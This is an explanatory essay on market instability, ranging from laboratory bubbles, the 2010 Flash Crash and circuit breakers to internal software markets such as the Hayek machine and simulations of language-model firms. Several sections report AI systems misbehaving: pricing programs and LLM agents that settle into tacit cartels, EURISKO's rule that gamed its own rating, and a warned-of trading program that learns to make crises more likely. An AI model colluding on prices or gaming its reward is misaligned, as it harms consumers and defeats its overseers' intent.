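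Bubbles were less common among people who had traded before, though they still occurred. Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore (2005) had groups of six trade in three markets and then replaced two or four of them with newcomers. No serious bubble followed, even when only two of the six had traded before. This is reassuring because real markets always include some experienced traders. But Reshmi Hussam, David Porter and Vernon Smith (2008) brought bubbles back among experienced traders by giving them more cash and making dividends more uncertain. People seem to learn how a particular market behaves, and that knowledge helps them less when conditions change.

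The hope of reselling isn't the whole explanation either. Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott (2001) prohibited resale and still saw prices rise far above the dividend value. Some participants had misunderstood the share, and part of the trading seems to have come from people being bored with nothing else to do.

### Half an hour in May 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. A report by staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced this "Flash Crash" to one large sale on a day when markets were already turbulent (*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, 2010).

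Investors were already worried about European government debt. Most of the trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. By early afternoon, standing orders to buy it had shrunk from $6 billion to $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

At 2.32 pm a mutual fund's computer program began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. An earlier sale of at least this size had taken the fund five hours, with people making some of the decisions.

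High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold little, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44. This trading increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If two firms pass 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, they add 10,000 to the volume and the program offers another 900, although nobody new wants to buy. Starting 13 seconds after 2.45, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 15 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The index fell another 1.7 per cent, and orders to buy shrank to $58 million.

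At 2.45 and 28 seconds the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. People could still place and cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied and began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2.51.

Individual shares were still falling. Many firms had switched off their trading programs because they didn't trust the prices or feared some disaster they hadn't heard about. Some trades took place at a penny and others at $100,000, against orders nobody had expected to be filled. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40 p.m.

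*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines the records of every account that traded the E-mini. It classes the 16 busiest firms as high-frequency traders, and together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Even with slower market makers included, the total stayed below 6,000, while long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors were buying. The high-frequency traders bought and sold during the crash as they always did, which was far too little to absorb the sale.

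This also answers the seller's defence, reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, that its order was only about 1 per cent of the day's volume. Volume measures how often contracts change hands, but the seller needed buyers willing to keep them.

Most of the difference went to arbitrageurs, who bought cheap futures and sold shares or index funds in other markets. Menkveld (2017) argues that this link between markets weakened, so a large seller could deal only with the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge, describing the same research, reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were the first to crash. That timing fits the argument, but something else, such as unreliable data, could have caused both the divergence and the crash. Later a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to misleading the market with large orders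 he intended to cancel, including some he placed that day. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

At 2.40 p.m. the S&P 500 was 4.35 per cent below the previous day's close, according to preliminary slides from the SEC (2010). It was 8.58 per cent below at its lowest and 3.30 per cent below at the end of the day. Worries about Europe might account for the fall that lasted, but they can't account for the crash itself, in which the index lost about 4 more percentage points and regained them within half an hour.

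### The case for letting prices move

Defenders of markets reply that a fixed price is often the wrong price. If bad weather cuts the onion crop from 50 sacks to 40, the price has to rise from 50 to 60 to balance demand. If it stays at 50, buyers want ten more sacks than there are, and the shopkeeper's friends may get onions ahead of the people who want them most. The block of flats in Mumbai that needed three tankers of water and could get only one faced the same kind of shortage, and holding prices steady there would have made the water supply less reliable.

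Milton Friedman went further in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates* (1953), arguing that speculators, like the merchant with the barn, generally calm prices. He thought speculators could make prices swing more only by buying high and selling low, so they would lose money and give up. But J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues showed in 1990 that informed speculators can profit by making a swing worse. If other people buy whatever has risen, a speculator can buy first, push the price up, and sell to them later.

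The defence works well for prices that follow the weather. It doesn't cover the laboratory bubbles, where there was no news, or the trades at a penny, which gave no useful information about a company.

### Pauses and periodic auctions

Supporters of circuit breakers, rules that stop trading after a large price movement, most often cite the five-second pause in 2010. The pause gave buyers time to return, but much of the selling was over when it began, and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

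In a less encouraging case, China introduced a rule in January 2016 that halted its share markets for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed them for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The markets closed early on the first day under the rule, and again three days later, within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. Investors who fear being locked in may rush to sell before a limit is reached, and Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that this can make a market fall faster as it nears the limit. The United States set its limits further apart, at 7 and 13 per cent. Its markets hit the 7 per cent limit on four days in March 2020 and reopened each time without reaching 13 per cent.

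Pausing one security at a time has a different drawback. After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. An arbitrageur can't easily keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds when some of them have stopped trading, so the pauses may have weakened the link that Menkveld thinks failed in 2010.

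A periodic auction slows trading all the time. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then makes all trades at one price, as the E-mini market did when it reopened. Eric Budish, who devised the method for allocating courses, recommended auctions every tenth of a second or so in a 2015 paper with Peter Cramton and John Shim. They studied gaps between the price of the E-mini and that of a fund tracking the same index. Firms spent heavily on speed, and between 2005 and 2011 the typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same. In an auction, arriving a millisecond earlier is rarely an advantage, so traders have to compete on price.

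Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas (2020) compared periodic auctions with continuous trading in the laboratory. With periodic auctions, people spent less on speed, trading cost less, and temporary shocks disturbed the market less. That makes periodic auctions a promising remedy for sudden collapses. They do much less to prevent bubbles, which have also appeared in laboratory markets that used only periodic auctions. In experiments by Ronald King and colleagues (1993), limits on how far prices could move in a period didn't prevent bubbles either, and may have encouraged them by making a crash seem less dangerous.

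### When a forecast makes itself come true

When onion farmers expect a high price, they plant more and the price comes out lower than they expected, but when investors expect a share to rise, they buy it and push its price up. *Monsters in the deep* (Jonathan Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's financial stability committee, describes a trader who sells an asset that is already cheap because more selling seems likely. The trader's forecast is correct, but the sale pushes the price further from what the asset is worth.

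Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes and colleagues (2009) isolated this difference in an experiment. Groups of six students forecast a price for 50 periods and earned money for accuracy. In some groups, a computer set the price at 60 minus 20/21 of the amount by which the average forecast exceeded 60, as in a market for crops. In others it added that amount, as in a market for shares. It applied the same small random changes to the price in both kinds of market. The equilibrium price was 60 in every group, and the students knew only roughly how the market worked. Prices in the crop-like markets soon settled near 60. In most of the share-like markets, prices drifted away from 60 in long swings. The students in these markets closely agreed on the next price, but they all misjudged the equilibrium.

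So markets for goods that people buy to use are usually stable, and markets for assets that people buy to resell are most prone to bubbles and sudden crashes. But the onion market swings if farmers respond strongly and look only at last year's price, and prices fail to settle in Scarf's example even though its three traders consume everything they buy. An asset can also trade steadily if people have learned what it is worth to them. Steven Gjerstad, David Porter and colleagues (2015) found that participants who first traded a durable good when they could not resell it stayed near equilibrium after the experimenters allowed resale.

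People can buy water to use or to resell. A household in Pune drinks its tanker load within days, so the price can't stay far above what people will pay for drinking water. In the Murray–Darling Basin, traders can buy water hoping to sell it for more later in the season, so the price depends partly on what they think other traders will pay.

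## Markets as a design for machine decisions

Programmers can build an internal market in a computer, where component programs bid against one another for resources or for the right to act, and their trades determine what the whole program does. Other programs trade in ordinary markets alongside people. Anyone who distrusts volatile prices has reason to worry about both, but the designer of an internal market writes its rules and has powers over it that no government has over an economy.

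### Food webs and trade webs

Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988), a companion to their *Markets and Computation*, compares markets with nature as models for software that improves without anyone designing all of it. Evolution produces impressive results, but wastefully. Trees put most of their growth into trunks to escape their neighbours' shade. If plants cooperated, they could cover the ground like grass and store that energy as sugar. Miller and Drexler argue that a system's rules determine which strategies last in it. Animals evolve teeth and armour because one animal can eat another without its consent. In a market where nobody can take goods by force, a trader has to offer something the owner wants.

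Human markets only approximate this rule because some people steal, but software can follow it exactly. A programming language can let one program reach another's data only by requesting it, and cryptography can make a currency that nobody can forge. Fraud would still be possible. Miller and Drexler expected it to be profitable at first and then decline as wary customers outlasted trusting ones.

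They based this on Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or cheat. The winner of both tournaments cooperated on its first move and then copied its opponent's previous move.

Miller and Drexler supported their claim that trade is mostly cooperative by pointing out that ecology textbooks print diagrams of who eats whom, while economics textbooks print diagrams of who trades with whom. They admitted that this proves nothing, and it is weak even as a hint, because a diagram of the wool trade would include the dye works and its customers but leave out the fishers downstream whose water the dye works pollutes.

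Miller and Drexler's argument about parasites is better. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO kept a collection of rules of thumb, some of which rated how interesting the others were, and highly rated rules got more computing time. One rule reached the top rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever the program found interesting. Lenat contained such parasites by protecting some rules from change, which also stopped those rules from improving. Miller and Drexler proposed charging rules for computing time in a currency that the rules can't create. Suppose two rules have 100 coins between them, and each round they pay each other 10 coins for praise and each spend 1 coin on computing time. The payments for praise cancel out, and the pair runs out of coins after 50 rounds unless somebody else buys something from them.

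Josh Hall quoted the passage about food webs to Mark Waser in their 2008 exchange about the morals of future machines. Waser had asked how to prevent cheating, since a single cheat among honest players wins but everyone suffers when many cheat. Hall answered that intelligence could prevent it, because clever agents can identify the cheats and be nasty only to them. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall predicted that machines would become more honest and morally better than people.

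Hall applied to machines in the world an argument that Miller and Drexler had made about programs inside a computer. Inside the computer, the programming language makes theft impossible. A machine that can break into a bank has no such constraint, and it may be cleverer than whoever is trying to catch it. Being better than the jungle is also a low standard for something that makes decisions about people.

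Miller and Drexler's software markets avoid one serious objection to real markets. A labourer who can't afford water goes thirsty, but a program that goes broke is not hurt, assuming that programs have no welfare of their own. The whole system can then be judged by how it treats people outside it. Miller and Drexler were less sure about price swings, and thought business cycles in software might be severe or might not occur at all. They suggested building markets without safeguards and watching what happened.

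### How bids choose an action

The best-known internal market is the Hayek machine, from Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). Each component program has a rule for when to act, an action, a bid and some wealth. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe how a later version works:

1. The programs bid for the right to act next.
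2. The highest bidder becomes the owner of the situation and pays its bid to the previous owner.
3. The new owner acts, and keeps any reward that follows.
4. The programs bid again, and the next winner pays this owner.

Suppose a machine earns 10 coins for bringing a drum of water to a house, and three programs do the work.

| Program | Pays | Receives | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a working well | 1 | 4 | 3 |
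| Fills the drum | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Drives to the house | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The household pays only the driver. The filler earns money because a full drum is worth 8 coins to the driver, and the finder earns money because a working well is worth 4 to the filler. The reward thus reaches programs that acted long before it arrived, and no one has to judge how much each contributed.

If a faulty program with 12 coins joins and bids 5, it outbids the filler, drops the drum down the well and loses its 5 coins, because no other program will pay to take over without a drum. After doing this twice, it has 2 coins left and can't outbid the filler again, as long as programs may not bid more than they own. A better driver could bid 9 and still make a profit, so competition pushes each bid towards what the situation is worth.

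Baum found that prices came to approximate future reward in this way, and that a new program could enter the market only if it could be expected to do better than its direct competitors. In the 2001 version, a program with more than 1,000 coins could create offspring, and all programs paid a tax on the computing time they used. Earlier versions removed any program that ran out of money. Baum tested his machine on Blocks World, a simulated table on which a program has to copy a stack of blocks. He reported that it solved far more complex problems than earlier learning programs had tackled there.

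Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call this design a "deep" market, because the whole situation passes down a chain of owners. They propose a "wide" market that splits the situation into separate goods. One program might own the drum and another the fuel, so both could work at once. Each would need to know only the prices of what it bought and sold, much as Hayek thought people did. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show that many ordinary neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, can in principle be rewritten as markets, with wealth in place of the usual training method.

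But a wide market needs prices for many goods at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume some procedure for calculating them, and note that the calculation is often intractable. Raising the price of whatever runs short works when the goods are substitutes. It can fail when they are complements, like a drum and the fuel to move it, or the bread and cheese in Scarf's example, where prices circled forever. This makes the wide market, the more ambitious design, more likely to be unstable. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh list proofs of when such markets settle among the most pressing needs. They also concede that blindly trying simple programs is much less efficient than the usual training, which calculates how to adjust each part of a network.

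Language models may ease that last problem by supplying better initial programs. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), language-model agents replace Baum's hand-written rules. According to its project page, the agents share one unchanging model and differ only in their prompts, which determine when an agent may bid and what it does if it wins. Payments run backwards, as in the Hayek machine. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* says its researchers used the system for mathematics, finance, scientific research, hardware design and the coordination of computing systems.

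### Budgets for moral theories

An internal market can also divide a decision among competing values. In *The Property Rights Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2022), the philosopher Harry Lloyd proposes this for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The person divides their resources among the theories in proportion to their confidence in each. They then spend each share as its theory recommends, or trade between shares when the trade is good according to both theories.

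Suppose Ann wants to give away 1,000 coins and 10 hours of her time. She is 60 per cent confident that only human welfare matters and 40 per cent confident that animals matter most, so she allots 600 coins and 6 hours to the human theory and 400 coins and 4 hours to the animal theory. The local charity for the poor mostly needs money, while the animal shelter mostly needs volunteers. If an hour is worth 50 coins on the human theory and 200 on the animal theory, swapping the human theory's 6 hours for the animal theory's 400 coins is a gain on both theories. Ann then gives all her money to the charity and all her time to the shelter.

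The main alternative is to add up how good each option is according to each theory, weighted by Ann's confidence in that theory. That requires a common unit for comparing the theories, and a theory on which the stakes are enormous can then determine every decision. Under Lloyd's rule, the animal theory has 40 per cent of the budget however high the stakes are on that theory. Like the product of utilities, this protects Ann against exaggerated stakes but also ignores stakes that really are higher. The rule also works less well when a choice can't be divided, such as whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, though a theory that loses one such decision might win another.

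The usual complaint about markets is that they give people weight according to what they happen to own. Here the weights come from Ann's reasons for believing each theory, which justify them far better than inheritance would. Volatility isn't much of a worry either, because her confidence probably changes slowly and no crowd of traders is trying to guess what the others will do.

### Reacting to old news

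Trouble is more likely when many programs react to the same information. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg studied this in *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (1988), which appeared in the same book as Miller and Drexler's papers. In their model, programs choose between resources, such as two computers. From time to time, each program chooses again, picking whichever resource seems better based on information that is late and not quite accurate.

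Suppose 100 jobs run on two identical computers, with 60 on the first. Every minute, 10 per cent of the jobs on each computer choose again, all picking whichever computer the latest report shows to be less busy. If the reports are current, the first computer soon has between 47 and 54 jobs. If they are five minutes old, jobs keep leaving the first computer for five minutes after it has become the less busy one. Its load falls to about 29 jobs, climbs to 72, and then keeps swinging between roughly 28 and 72.

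This repeats the onion farmers' mistake every few minutes. Huberman and Hogg also considered jobs that run better when a few related ones share a computer but slow down when it gets crowded. With long enough delays, the swings could become chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start led to a completely different path. Errors in the information sometimes helped, because fewer jobs switched at the same moment when their estimates of the loads were wrong in different ways. However, the jobs could then settle on a division that was slower than the best one.

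Hogg and Huberman offered a remedy in *Controlling Chaos in Distributed Systems* (1991). They used a variety of programs that interpreted the reports differently, such as by assuming different delays, and increased the numbers of those that did well. This stabilized even chaotic systems in their simulations. The remedy suits an internal market, which already rewards success. But Michael Youssefmir and Huberman later found that a system that is stable overall can still have sudden bursts of switching as its mix of strategies drifts. A trial run without such bursts is therefore weak evidence that they won't occur later.

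A Hayek machine is less exposed to stampedes, because only one program acts at a time. But price changes pass back from buyer to seller slowly, one sale at a time. Suppose the household starts paying 5 coins for a drum instead of 10. A driver that still bids 8 loses 3 coins on every trip, and with 30 coins saved it can make eight trips before it has too little to bid 8 again. During those trips the filler still receives 8 coins and has no sign that the household is paying less. The machine therefore makes its early decisions on an out-of-date price that looks stable.

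### Five shops run by language models

Most AI systems that trade will do so alongside other firms, in markets that no single designer controls. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which language models ran five competing firms for 365 days. The firms all sold the same good. Each started with 500 in cash and paid 1 per unit, plus overheads of 2 a day. Every day, about 30 shoppers each looked at a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. Any firm whose cash fell below zero left the market permanently.

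The table gives the results when each shopper compared three firms. Karten and colleagues ran every setting three times.

| Model | Share of firms bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

In the worst runs, firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Most failed, and the survivor then charged more than three times the cost of the good. Sonnet's firms settled at a price that kept all five in business, without being told to.

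Next, Karten and colleagues told some of the firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When shoppers looked at only one firm, three of these "stabilising firms" out of five were enough to cut the bankruptcy rate to between 0.13 and 0.20 under all three models. When shoppers compared three firms, it took five stabilising firms to achieve this under Gemini. When shoppers compared all five, more than 65 per cent of firms failed under every model, even if every firm was a stabilising firm.

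Better-informed buyers made things worse because they gave firms more reason to undercut each other. A shopper who sees only one price can't reward a cheaper firm, but if everyone compares all five, a firm that undercuts the rest by a cent goes from about 6 customers a day to 30. With 6 customers, each firm has to charge about 1.33 to cover its overheads, so a price war down to cost ruins them all. Economists would expect some firms to close in such a market, since one shop could serve all 30 people with one set of overheads, so the bankruptcies alone don't show that anything went wrong. The clearer harm is the price shoppers paid afterwards.

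The figures are also less reliable than they look. Three runs of five firms make only 15 firms, so 0.87 means 13 of them, and their outcomes are not independent within a run. With three stabilising firms, GPT's bankruptcy rate was above 0.80, higher than with none. The simulation also taxes 5 per cent of each firm's cash every day. By the paper's formula, a firm that sold everything at cost would be broke in 51 days, compared with 250 without the tax, while real shops usually have more time to notice a mistake.

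Still, the differences between models are hard to explain away, and they complicate the lesson of Gode and Sunder's random bidding programs, which suggested that a market's results depend mostly on its rules. Here the rules were identical, but the number of bankruptcies ranged from zero to 13 depending on which model ran the firms.

Another of the experiments bears on Miller and Drexler's prediction about fraud. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and one deceiver controlled several of the sellers. When buyers' complaints ruined a false seller's reputation, the deceiver replaced it with a new one. When 3 of the 12 sellers were false, those 3 took less than 5 per cent of the revenue. When 9 were false, they took between 10 and 17 per cent, and the number of bids fell from about ten a round to six. The buyers were wary enough to avoid most of the fraud, but honest sellers also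 lost many sales. Miller and Drexler's unforgeable trademarks wouldn't have prevented this, because in their market anyone may invent a new name.

Karten and colleagues trained a small model, by trial and error in the simulation, to keep its prices steady. This raised the survival rate of the ordinary competitors around it from zero to 68 per cent, and prices settled near 2. The opponents were fixed copies of one model, so nobody yet knows how well the training would work against rivals that adapt.

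### Prices that hold too well

A competition authority might prosecute shopkeepers who agreed never to follow one another's price cuts, but pricing programs can arrive at much the same result without an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues had programs compete on price in a simulated market. Each program continually updated its estimate of the long-term profit from every price it could charge, given the previous round's prices. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

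After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the pricing programs typically charged well above the competitive price and earned most of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to their earlier prices. High prices alone might only mean that the programs had learned badly, but a punishment followed by a return to high prices is how a cartel deters its members from undercutting one another.

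Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds. That requirement was for a while a good reason not to worry, because so many rounds would take a shop a long time. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), found that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Karten and colleagues cite a 2025 test called Vending-Bench Arena, in which leading models competed at running vending machines and formed what amounted to price cartels.

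Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, their margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

Financial traders can collude as well. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that simulated traders that learn from experience can keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement. Sometimes they learn to punish one another for trading too aggressively, and sometimes they all draw the same mistaken lesson from bad experiences and become too cautious. Either way, prices reflect less of what the traders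 know.

So the same kind of technology can produce a price war or a cartel, and judging markets by how steady their prices are would favour the cartel. The overall score that Karten and colleagues propose for economic behaviour has a similar gap. It rises when firms stay in business, keep prices steady and make profits, and when buyers detect fraud, but it includes no direct penalty for high prices.

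John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2021) compared pricing programs that learned only from the price they had charged with programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned. The second kind ended up much closer to competitive prices. A designer who controls all the programs could therefore choose that kind, but a firm choosing its own software would presumably prefer the kind that makes more money.

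### What supervisors worry about

Financial supervisors have mostly worried about crashes. *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, published by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in April 2025, warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell at the same time. It added that a trading program might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee argued that British authorities were exposing the financial system to serious harm by waiting to see what happened, and called for AI-specific stress tests.

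Both bodies described possible dangers, but some laboratory evidence is more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a trading task from earlier research on herding. The models relied more on their own information than people had, and followed the crowd less. That suggests AI traders might produce fewer bubbles. But when told to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd where doing so was profitable, and a real trading firm would probably give them that instruction.

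Good individual judgement also doesn't prevent every kind of crash. Many of the programs that shut themselves off in the Flash Crash were responding sensibly to the information they had. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) concludes that making each trading program safe isn't enough if the exchange's rules reward harmful behaviour. A program may learn to race for speed, delay its orders or withdraw from the market because the rules make this profitable. The paper proposes that exchanges write their rules in a mathematical form, so that it is possible to prove which behaviour they allow. A simulation tests only some of the possible cases, which is a fair criticism of experiments with three runs per setting. But this is a position paper, and a proof about how an exchange matches orders can't show that traders will keep buying in a panic.

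### What a designer can set

The owner of an internal market has much more control than any exchange does. A government that wants to redistribute wealth has to guess at people's needs and abilities, and people may work less if it taxes them. A designer can read every program's account and move coins between accounts overnight. But in a Hayek machine, wealth also records which programs have been useful. If the designer gave another 12 coins to the program that drops drums down the well, it would drop two more drums. Lloyd's budgets avoid this problem because they represent Ann's confidence in a theory, which doesn't depend on how well the theory has traded.

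A designer can also limit how fast prices change, for example by letting a bid change by at most 10 per cent a trip. This reduces the harm from a false report, but after the household cuts its payment to 5 coins, a driver needs seven trips to cut its bid from 8 to 4. Pausing the market has a drawback too. A futures exchange can stop for five seconds while buyers return, but a program steering the water tanker can't, unless it has a safe way to stop.

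Limits on what programs can do are probably more dependable than instructions. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 small worlds, each with six language-model agents that earned energy by solving computer-security puzzles and dropped out if they ran out. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents helped others who were close to running out, but transfers between agents fell from 41 to 1 in four worlds where energy no longer affected survival. Elections mattered more when the winner could hand out the puzzles, with inequality 0.085 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than in worlds where the winner only had a title.

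Four worlds is a very small sample, but the pattern fits Agent Bazaar, where the stabilising firms were only instructed to hold their prices, and the instruction failed under strong competition. A price floor enforced by software would at least have stopped those firms from selling below cost.

The designer still has to decide what to reward. In *Comparative Ecology*, money comes from outside funders who pay for results, so the programs that meet the funders' criteria prosper, whatever those criteria are. Miller and Drexler thought that software could largely avoid pollution, because processor time and memory have clear owners. But if the finder in the water machine drains a neighbour's well, no program loses money unless somebody has made the reward depend on that harm. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope that people could correct any part of such a machine by adding a trader that profits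 when its changes help. This too works only if the reward correctly measures whether the changes help.

A designer could pay 10 coins for a drum delivered to a house without water and 1 coin for one delivered to a swimming pool. The programs would still respond to payments rather than thirst, but the machine would learn to serve the houses without water first. In that sense an internal market can carry out a benevolent rule, although the benevolence comes from whoever set the payments. Miller and Drexler also imagined a system open to the public, in which users would shape the software through "their market power as consumers". Because the money would come from users, the labourer would again have only as much influence as she could afford.

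### A single optimiser

Many programs make decisions by giving every option a score and choosing the highest. Because they contain no market, they avoid internal price wars and stampedes. They also give the same answer to the same question as long as nobody changes them, so if the score is wrong, they make the same mistake every time.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the sickest patients, but it ranked people by how much their treatment was likely to cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically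 from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The program consistently treated spending as a measure of need, much as a water market does when it sends the last drum to the builder.

Steadiness did make the fault easier to study, because the researchers could compare scores with medical records and find the same error throughout. A market of several hundred programs, some going broke and others multiplying, may behave differently next month from how it did in the test. That risk is a good reason to prefer the simpler design where a rare large error would be disastrous and there is no safe way to stop. It is a weaker reason for tasks like sharing out computing time, where an occasional bad minute does little harm and nobody knows enough to write a central plan.

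Few studies have compared markets with other methods on the same task, but some have done so for controlling temperature in buildings. Huberman and Scott Clearwater (1995) had programs for individual offices trade cool air in an auction, and reported that this kept temperatures closer to the target than the building's existing system did. Fredrik Ygge and Hans Akkermans repeated the comparison in simulation for *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (1999). Ordinary controllers that each managed one office without trading did slightly better than the auction, and a central controller with data from every office did better still. Ygge and Akkermans then built a market whose programs made better use of the information in their own offices, and it performed as well as the central controller.
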